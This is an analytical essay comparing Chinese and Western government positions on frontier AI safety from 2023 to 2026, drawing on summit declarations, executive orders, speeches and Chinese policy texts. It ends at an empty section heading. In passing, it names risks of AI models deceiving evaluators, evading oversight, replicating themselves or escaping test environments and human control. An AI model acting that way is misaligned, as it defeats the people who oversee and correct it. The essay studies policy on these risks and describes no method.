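# Whether China and the West traded places on AI safety after 2024

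## The claim that China and the West traded places, and where each stood in 2023 and 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments began to treat it as a subject for diplomacy in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United States and the United Kingdom led this effort. The British government convened the first international summit on the dangers of such models, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on them. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in 2025. Three weeks later, China signed the declaration of a summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Paris AI Summit* (2025). Chinese leaders went on to speak often of keeping AI safe and under human control. This led some observers to make the role-reversal claim, that China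 had taken up the emphasis on AI safety that Western governments had dropped.

### Who made the claim

Yaqi Li makes the claim most compactly in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest held by a China blog at the University of California San Diego. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, a White House official rejected global governance of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Li called this a reversal of the two countries' roles from two years earlier. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a report from Shanghai's World AI Conference, brought the idea to a wider audience. It describes a "void of conscience" left by Trump's turnabout and a China that looks like the "default steward" of the problem.

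A year before that report, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) argued the Western half of the claim. Kraus noted that the word "safety" does not appear in the 2025 statement on AI by the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, though the group's 2023 code of conduct had covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. He saw a similar move away from safety at NATO and the Munich Security Conference, and held Trump only partly responsible.

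Other people also noticed a change in China, but they saw the two sides converging on the same concerns rather than trading places. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, read a safety study of about 20 models by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and found its results close to those of Western researchers. Clark (2025) wrote in a headline in *Import AI 422* that China cares about the same safety risks as "us". A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise described recognition of the most extreme risks as "no longer one-sided".

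Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, doubts that China and the West have even converged. He thinks Western researchers see a familiar word in Chinese documents and assume it has the meaning they are used to. Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that by September 2026 neither government had agreed to slow anything down. This doesn't fit well with either the claim that they converged or the claim that they traded places.

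### What the words mean

Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from frontier AI. Such harms include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or correct. The definition excludes many other problems that people also call AI safety, such as biased hiring software.

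An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Chinese companies have released many such models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments from July 2026, that the risks of releasing them grow as the models become more powerful. The Chinese government's 2023 text on AI governance calls for open-source release in a passage on the equal right of all countries to develop AI. Beijing can therefore see open release as a matter of fairness, while people worried about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can see it as a hazard.

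The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全). It covers both safety (no accidents) and security (no threats, including threats to the state), so a translator has to choose. A draft Chinese standard on generative AI had "security" in its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote "safety" in most places, because they judged that the text mainly concerned accidents and unforeseen problems.

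One sentence from July 2024 shows how much can hang on the choice. The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The word is *anquan*, and a reader could take the sentence in at least three ways:

- **Censorship.** Oversight could mean policing what chatbots write about politics. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who works from Chinese sources, ruled this out, because the document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section.
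- **Cybersecurity.** The call comes immediately after one to strengthen "the cybersecurity system", so it could concern hacking and data theft.
- **Loss of control and other disasters.** The same subsection covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into the "safety and controllability" of large general-purpose models.

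*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) concluded that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but that it remained unclear which ones. An official explainer published with the plenum decision had added to the uncertainty, because it mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but no frontier risks.

In other documents, the political meaning clearly comes first. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version of the generative AI standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Its full English title continues with "Basic Safety Requirements", so it carries both senses. Colville found that the standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One of the drafting bodies helped write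 sample test questions that treat the democratization of Taiwan as a case of "undermining national unity". A company can do better in that category by censoring more, which does not improve frontier safety.

### Where each stood in 2023 and 2024

**The United States.** Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to require developers of very large models to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the trained parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. The order's definition of these models closely matches frontier safety because it covered models that could make CBRN weapons easier for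 non-experts to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

The order went well beyond voluntary promises, but it rested on one president's signature, so the next president could quickly revoke it. Concern for safety in Washington also did not replace rivalry with China. A year before the order, the same administration had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this history. In 2023, the supposed year of American leadership on safety, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was already using China's lead in regulation as an argument. He cited China's AI rules as a "wake up call" and warned against letting Beijing write the rules of the road, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

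**The United Kingdom.** The government planned to lead through expertise and diplomacy. In early 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Safety Institute, and in November it hosted the Bletchley summit. These steps gave the UK money, technical staff and a convening role, but no legal powers over developers. Kraus noted that ministers were still putting off AI legislation in 2025.

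The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, strictly regulates others, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), many people regarded the EU as the gold standard of AI rulemaking until the Paris summit, where its leaders put competition first. But France, Germany and Italy had already opposed the Act's rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, although France itself had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. Kraus connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. Trump's election came a year later, so it cannot explain the three countries' opposition.

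**China.** Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed his order. Within the week, China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly, according to the covering letter to *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, 2023). The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), already contained the wording that matters most for the role-reversal claim, asking organisations that develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also proposes testing based on levels of risk, and joint work against misuse by terrorists.

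Those lines are a small part of a document with eleven proposals. Much of the rest concerns sovereignty, the rights of developing countries and opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", which is almost certainly a complaint about the American chip controls. The text does not explain how people might lose control of an AI system or mention biological or chemical weapons. It covers frontier risk in much less depth than Biden's order, and it is not binding.

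Sheehan traced the phrase about human control to ethical norms that an expert committee of China's science ministry issued in September 2021. In July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that states should put safety and human control first and coordinate internationally, according to the summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of "red lines" that AI must not cross. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Concordia is a Beijing AI safety organisation, so it has some interest in the field looking active. Most of the research came from universities. Sheehan found that China's leading companies produced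 relatively little, unlike those in the United States.

The rules China enforced had a different focus from its speeches. Its first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the "safety/security evaluations" they required served mainly to stop politically sensitive content. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argue that after ChatGPT, Beijing put economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility first to help its companies catch up. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, similarly recalls that officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant and low priority while Chinese models lagged. These accounts are compatible with the speeches, since a government can ask the world to keep AI under human control while spending its own effort on growth and censorship.

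### Four claims in one

The role-reversal claim runs together several questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, now warns in its AI Safety Governance Framework about models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), and China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A model in China needs official approval before release, yet no law requires testing whether it would help with chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. Statements about safety can also serve other purposes, and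 Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Chinese diplomacy on AI safety as part of a contest over who sets the standards.

Whether China changed and whether it traded places with the United States are separate questions. China could come to look more safety-minded without changing at all, if the United States moved. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we could score each government's emphasis on frontier safety out of ten, and that in 2023 Washington gets 7 and Beijing 4. If Washington drops to 2 over the next two years and Beijing stays at 4, Beijing ranks higher without having changed. If instead Beijing climbs to 7 and Washington stays at 7, China has changed a great deal, but the two governments are tied and have not traded places.

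Li's example from the Security Council looks like the first case. China endorsed international coordination there in 2025, but its ambassador had already done so in July 2023. The United States had initiated the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored and which passed unanimously in March 2024. So at the UN, the American position changed more than the Chinese one. Beijing may also have changed its position elsewhere. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, dates Xi's first known remark specifically about losing control of AI to July 2026.

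"The West" is too broad a category for this comparison because its governments differ on AI policy. France and the UK took different positions on the Paris declaration. California, Texas and Utah kept passing AI laws in 2025 while Congress considered banning most such state laws. The question therefore needs separate answers for the US federal government, the US states, the UK and the EU.

Like *anquan*, the English term "AI safety" can mean several things. In American politics it has sometimes covered misinformation, diversity and climate change, and Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that it is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends removing those three subjects from a federal guide to AI risk. When the UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither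 step shows by itself that a government has stopped caring about bioweapons or loss of control. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes Beijing's idea of AI safety as including cyberattacks, systems that escape human control and politically sensitive information. (VOA is the US government's broadcaster, but Chinese critics of censorship and Chinese regulators would both recognise this description.) More talk of *anquan* could therefore mean more concern about any of these subjects.

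### The kinds of evidence

Declarations and speeches show what a government wants others to hear, and they are easy to make. For example, Sheehan pointed out that the declaration China signed at Bletchley put no new requirements on anyone and that Beijing had long feared exclusion from international rule-making, so it had a reason to sign whatever it thought of the risks. A speech is better evidence when it departs from what the same leader used to say.

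Government institutes can be judged by their budgets, staff and assignments, which may not match their names. Laws and technical standards show what a state is prepared to require, provided one checks which harms they cover and whether they are binding. National plans discuss safety alongside growth and military strength, so they give some idea of priorities. Company reports and independent tests cover the models themselves, which can be well or poorly protected regardless of how much their government talks about safety.

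The incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence. AI agents broke into outside organisations, heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace, and governments had to respond when restraint would have meant giving something up.

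## What the declarations of the Western-led AI summits say

Governments held four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026: at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced a joint text. The claim that China and the West traded places relies heavily on the Paris text, which China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Summit declarations are negotiated compromises, so they reflect both what the host wanted on the agenda and what the other governments would accept in public. None of the four declarations is legally binding. The summits were also only loosely "Western-led". Britain hosted the first and ran the second with South Korea, France hosted the third with India as co-host, and India hosted the fourth.

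### The four texts side by side

Official copies of all four texts are public. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives the Bletchley text and its signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reprints all the documents from Seoul. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of signatories, and *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the New Delhi text.

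| Summit and text | Who signed | Risks named | Commitments on frontier safety | Growth, access and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023: *The Bletchley Declaration* | 28 countries and the EU. China, the US and the UK all signed. | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or from problems of control; cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Study the risks together, write national policies based on risk, support a research network | A few passages on "pro-innovation" rules and help for developing countries |
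| **Seoul**, May 2024: *Seoul Declaration* (leaders) and *Seoul Ministerial Statement* | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. The US and UK signed both, China neither. | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris; promote outside testing; link the safety institutes | In the ministers' statement, four paragraphs on innovation and three on inclusivity, against six on safety |
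| **Paris**, February 2025: *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, the US and UK did not. | Threats to "information integrity"; also inequality, concentrated markets, energy use and effects on work | Nothing new; a polite reference to earlier voluntary commitments | Most of the text: access, open models, jobs, energy, industrial recovery, avoiding market concentration |
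| **New Delhi**, February 2026: *AI Impact Summit Declaration* | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. China, the US and the UK all signed. | None by name; only "potential security aspects" | None; support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of tools | Nearly all of the text: cheap access, economic growth, skills, science, energy efficiency |

Much of the Bletchley Declaration is about AI in general, but one long paragraph deals with frontier models. There the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of "unintended issues of control". China signed the declaration in 2023, as did the United States. The governments made modest promises to study the risks together and write their own policies, with allowance for different national circumstances and legal systems.

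On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies, issued a narrower statement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company among the participants. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

The Seoul ministers covered frontier safety in more detail than any other summit did. They said a model could pose severe risks if it gave terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it escaped human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating people or replicating itself without permission. They also accepted a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of such models.

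Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which doesn't explain why China is not among the signatories. The leaders' declaration includes a promise to "protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing would be unlikely to sign, but the ministers' statement has no such phrase. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul lists, so an absence doesn't prove that a government disliked the contents.

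China signed the broad texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not those on testing and thresholds. Its signature in Paris is weak evidence of a new commitment to frontier safety, because the Paris statement contained much less on that subject than the Bletchley declaration it had signed 15 months earlier.

### The promise on thresholds

A threshold here is a level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. For example, governments could agree that a model crosses the threshold if it lets people with no laboratory training complete a hard step in making a pathogen, when similar people with a search engine fail. A testing body in London and a developer in California might still disagree about a result, but they would be judging it by the same standard.

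At Seoul, the ministers said they planned to identify such thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The British government described this more firmly than the ministers had. It announced in a press release that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Although the ministers had stated only an ambition to develop proposals, it had a definite subject and a deadline, so its outcome can be checked.

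The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds, proposes none and sets no new deadline. Its one paragraph on trust and safety praises the two earlier summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". It then covers transparency and information integrity, which in practice mostly means disinformation. At Seoul, 16 developers had separately promised to publish their own safety frameworks before Paris, and that promise did not depend on the governments' work.

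Of the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement, 21 signed the Paris declaration, as did the EU, even though it omitted the promise. France, the host, was among them. The omission therefore cannot be blamed only on the United States and the United Kingdom, which had made the promise but did not sign in Paris. China had never made the promise. The governments that had set themselves a public deadline let it pass without mentioning it, though officials may have kept working on thresholds in private.

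### What happened in Paris

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. France called it the "AI Action Summit", whereas the Bletchley meeting had been an "AI Safety Summit". Before it opened, the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* listed three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Severe risks from frontier models were not a separate objective.

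President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote France as a place to build AI. On its eve he announced plans for €109 billion of investment in the country's AI sector. The organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry that the United States and China dominate, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron joked that France would "plug, baby, plug" rather than "drill, baby, drill", offering its nuclear power to supply the large amounts of electricity that AI data centres need.

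The official statement had the same practical emphasis but paid more attention to poorer countries. It announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to track AI's effects on work. It also recorded that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time.

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, in what Reuters described as his first major international speech since taking office. He opened by saying that an earlier conference had been about safety and that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead.

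Vance spent most of the rest of his speech attacking regulation. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive rules could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit companies already at the top. He complained about two European laws in particular, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and their content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects personal data. Someone could object to both laws and still want governments to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Vance still asked for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it".

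Vance's remarks on safety were briefer and more dismissive. The best-known line, quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, is that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added later that not all concerns about safety should be dropped, but that the priority now was opportunity. None of his four main points was about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and he mostly passed over these dangers rather than arguing that they were small.

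Vance did take one danger seriously. He accused hostile foreign governments of using AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI from them, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Keeping powerful models away from hostile actors is somewhat relevant to frontier safety, but it doesn't address the risk of a developer being unable to control its own model.

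People who thought AI policy had become too cautious welcomed the speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary, European-style regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over the technology. Vance's speech is much better evidence of a change in Washington than the missing signature. The US government signed a warning about catastrophic harm at the November 2023 summit, but its vice-president told the successor to that summit that safety was no longer the subject.

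### Two refusals and one signature

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American reasons have to be inferred mainly from Vance's speech, which demanded fewer rules. That was hard to reconcile with a text devoted to inclusive and sustainable AI, with plans for more international governance.

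China had good reasons to sign the Paris statement, which calls for narrower digital divides, help for developing countries and a role for the United Nations. China had already asked for all three in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The statement also favours open AI models, which China promotes, and lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next "milestones". China Daily's (2025) report on the signing led with human-centred AI and the effort to close digital divides. China gave up nothing by signing, and it could side with about 60 governments while the United States declined to sign. The launch of CnAISDA that same month is more telling than the signature because it involved creating an organisation.

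(The counts differ slightly. The Canadian list has 60 names, while Climate Action reported 63, with 61 countries rather than 58. Neither count includes the United States or the United Kingdom.)

The statement required almost nothing of its signatories on frontier safety, so refusing to sign it does not show a retreat from frontier safety. If Britain had signed, it would have endorsed a text that omitted the threshold work Britain itself had launched at Seoul. The refusal is consistent with Britain caring either less or more about severe risks, and choosing between these readings requires evidence about what the British government did elsewhere. For the United States, the speech removes most of the doubt about what the administration wanted to emphasise, and the refusal adds little further evidence.

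Observers disagreed about the summit as a whole. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the European Policy Centre in Brussels thought it had set safety aside. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three academics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from talk of threats to humanity's survival.

Both camps agree that the summits' agenda changed, but they disagree about whether this was a loss. Supporters of the change argue that AI already affects work, privacy and competition, and that governments have limited attention for dangers that may never arrive. Critics argue that states can regulate jobs and privacy at home, while shared limits on the most dangerous models need international agreement, which takes years and is hard to improvise in an emergency. The critics' argument seems stronger on what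 summits are for, but it doesn't show that the earlier summits were achieving much, and the fate of the thresholds suggests they weren't.

The shift involved many more governments than the two that refused to sign the Paris statement. France set the agenda, and the other signatories accepted the result. According to the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), the statement "builds on the work" of Bletchley and Seoul. It acknowledges both summits but carries forward very little of their work on frontier models. Whether a government signed was also a poor guide to what it did later. The EU signed and afterwards loosened some of its own AI rules, while the UK refused and kept a government institute that tests frontier models.

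### New Delhi, where all three signed

The split over signatures lasted one year. The United States and the United Kingdom are both on the Indian government's list of endorsers for the New Delhi declaration, as are China, the EU, Russia and Iran. The text had 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised the total to 91 within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). (The embassy's copy has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two.)

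The 2026 declaration contains even less about frontier safety than the Paris one, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The closest section is titled "Secure and Trusted AI", and one of its phrases appears to be a weaker version of a sentence from the 2023 Bletchley declaration. Bletchley called it "especially urgent" for governments to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks" and how to address them, whereas the 2026 text says it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the fairly short document.

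India had wanted a different kind of summit from the start, and The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted its focus on development with the attention to frontier risks at the three earlier meetings, although that description fits Paris poorly. The new focus also changed what people meant by testing. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explained that one commitment made alongside the declaration was to evaluate how well AI systems work across languages and cultures. Such evaluations are useful to speakers of Tamil or Swahili, but they do not test for the dangerous capabilities that the Seoul ministers wanted to measure.

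The New Delhi declaration leaves safety to industry and to voluntary measures, and it promises respect for national sovereignty, so Washington could sign it without giving up anything Vance had said in Paris. The American signature therefore does not mark a return to the position of 2023. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, saw the declaration as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation.

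The British signature is harder to explain. The UK declined to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that it was too vague on governance and too thin on national security, yet it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was worse on both counts. Ministers may have valued good relations with India, or decided that staying out a second time would achieve nothing. They may also have preferred to side with Washington on both occasions, which would fit the two decisions better than the reason they gave in Paris. The signatures alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

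Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most people expected. Some participants who had hoped that countries other than the United States and China would gain more influence over AI left with mixed feelings.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is again among the host's stated aims, though only in the word "safe". The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the meeting and estimated the cost of the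 main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It plans no meeting of heads of state and government, to save money, Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

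## What Chinese leaders and Chinese-hosted forums say

Chinese officials present their ideas on AI at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai has hosted every year since 2018. It combines a trade fair with speeches by political leaders. China doesn't have to negotiate the wording of texts issued there with the US or UK, so they show what it wants better than the summit declarations it signed. But their main audience is still foreign, especially the governments of developing countries.

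Xi Jinping expressed some concern about risk as early as his letter to the first World AI Conference, which mentioned "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance (quoted in Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*).

### The 2024 declaration and the 2025 plan

The city of Shanghai released a declaration during the July 2024 conference, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has five sections, and one of them, "Maintaining AI safety", takes up about 260 of the 1,040 words in the English text. Much of that section concerns data protection, hacking and disinformation. It also calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and promises to keep terrorists and criminal groups from using AI for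 illegal activities. The section does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, spoke at that conference and again in July 2025. Concordia AI, which had staff at the 2025 opening, reported in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that Li acknowledged that AI's risks were attracting widespread attention, asked for more agreement on how to balance development with safety, and said that humanity should always control AI. Officials published only a summary of the speech, and it covered some of these subjects in less depth than Li had. Concordia found little in the summary that he hadn't said the year before.

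The conference also released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Chinese foreign ministry posted the same day. It has 13 articles, and Article 10, on safety, is slightly longer than any other. That article calls on countries to assess risks in good time, manage AI systems by category and tier, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also recommends more research on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) and ways of tracing misuse. About a fifth of it concerns data security and personal information. Article 12 proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

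The plan names specific kinds of measure (testing, grading by risk and emergency response) but doesn't work out any of them. The 2024 declaration did not include emergency response. The plan doesn't define an emergency, specify whom a developer should call if a model copies itself out of its test environment, or make any government responsible for warning the others. It also sets no level of risk at which testing becomes compulsory. Concordia noted that the plan appeared under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified a body to carry it out.

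### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening address. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's collection of comments that his most detailed remarks on AI had previously come at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, and that outsiders had seen only summaries. This time the government published the full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

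Safety was the second of Xi's four main points. He said AI should be "secure and controllable" and always remain under human control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Rough word counts of the official English texts show how much of the plan and the speech covers each main subject. The rest of each text covers subjects such as data, energy, culture and the role of the United Nations.

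| Subject | Action Plan, July 2025 (about 1,600 words) | Xi's speech, July 2026 (about 1,350 words) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and control, in total** | About 160 words (10%), in Article 10 | About 185 words (14%) |
| **Frontier risk** | No specific danger; only "unprecedented risks and challenges" | "Loss of control", once; "inherent and secondary risks" |
| **Controllability** | Two mentions, both in the introduction | Three mentions, besides "loss of control" |
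| **Capacity-building for developing countries** | About 125 words (8%), in Article 12 | About 300 words (22%), including the passage on WAICO |
| **Open source** | About 105 words (7%) | One sentence (1%) |
| **Industry, innovation and infrastructure** | About 330 words (21%) | About 200 words (15%) |

Safety made up a larger share of Xi's speech than of the Action Plan, but less than in the 2024 declaration, where it was a quarter of the text. These counts are crude, because a speech contains greetings and proverbs that a declaration does not. Still, they don't fit the idea that safety has gradually come to dominate China's message. Of the 185 words on safety in the speech, 26 are a complaint about countries "overstretching the national security concept", which is probably aimed at American export controls.

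Xi's promises on development aid were more specific than those on safety. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and access to a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Anyone can check in 2031 whether China delivered the training places. The safety promises include no number, deadline or responsible agency, so it would be hard to show that China had failed to keep them.

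The Action Plan connected open source with safety by asking for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". Xi encouraged open source in his first point and discussed risk in his second, but didn't say what should happen when a model is too dangerous to release openly. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Kristy Loke sees openness as central to all four of Xi's points, in the broad sense of sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as models.

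The official English translation also settles some ambiguities in the Chinese. Xi asks how to ensure *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety", when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation uses "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety".

### Old phrases and new ones

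Most of the safety vocabulary in these texts predates the supposed exchange of roles. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already covered human control, testing by level of risk and misuse by terrorists. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes the 2024 Shanghai Declaration as a way to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017.

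Even the goals of WAICO, China's new intergovernmental body, largely repeat earlier suggestions. In July 2024, China Daily reported that Li Qiang had suggested deeper cooperation on innovation, inclusive development that narrows the digital divide, and joint governance to keep AI benevolent. A year later, official media listed nearly the same three goals as the purposes of the proposed organisation.

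Emergency response and the sharing of threat information first appeared in the conference texts in 2025, and early warning followed in 2026. The most important addition is Xi's phrase "loss of control" (失控). As far as Arcesati knows, he had used it before only at a Politburo session in January 2026, about future technologies in general. Because the phrase departs from Xi's usual language, it is better evidence of a change than another promise of human control would have been.

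His meaning is less certain. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees a hint of concern about the models themselves in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. But an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. Someone could worry about losing those without expecting any AI system to deceive its developers or escape.

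Xiaomeng Lu, in the same DigiChina collection, writes that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place and had discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier. She calls this a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst who attended the conference, calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking". Lu's description fits the text better, since the new warning is half a sentence in a speech mostly about cooperation and growth.

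### The safety programme around the official stage

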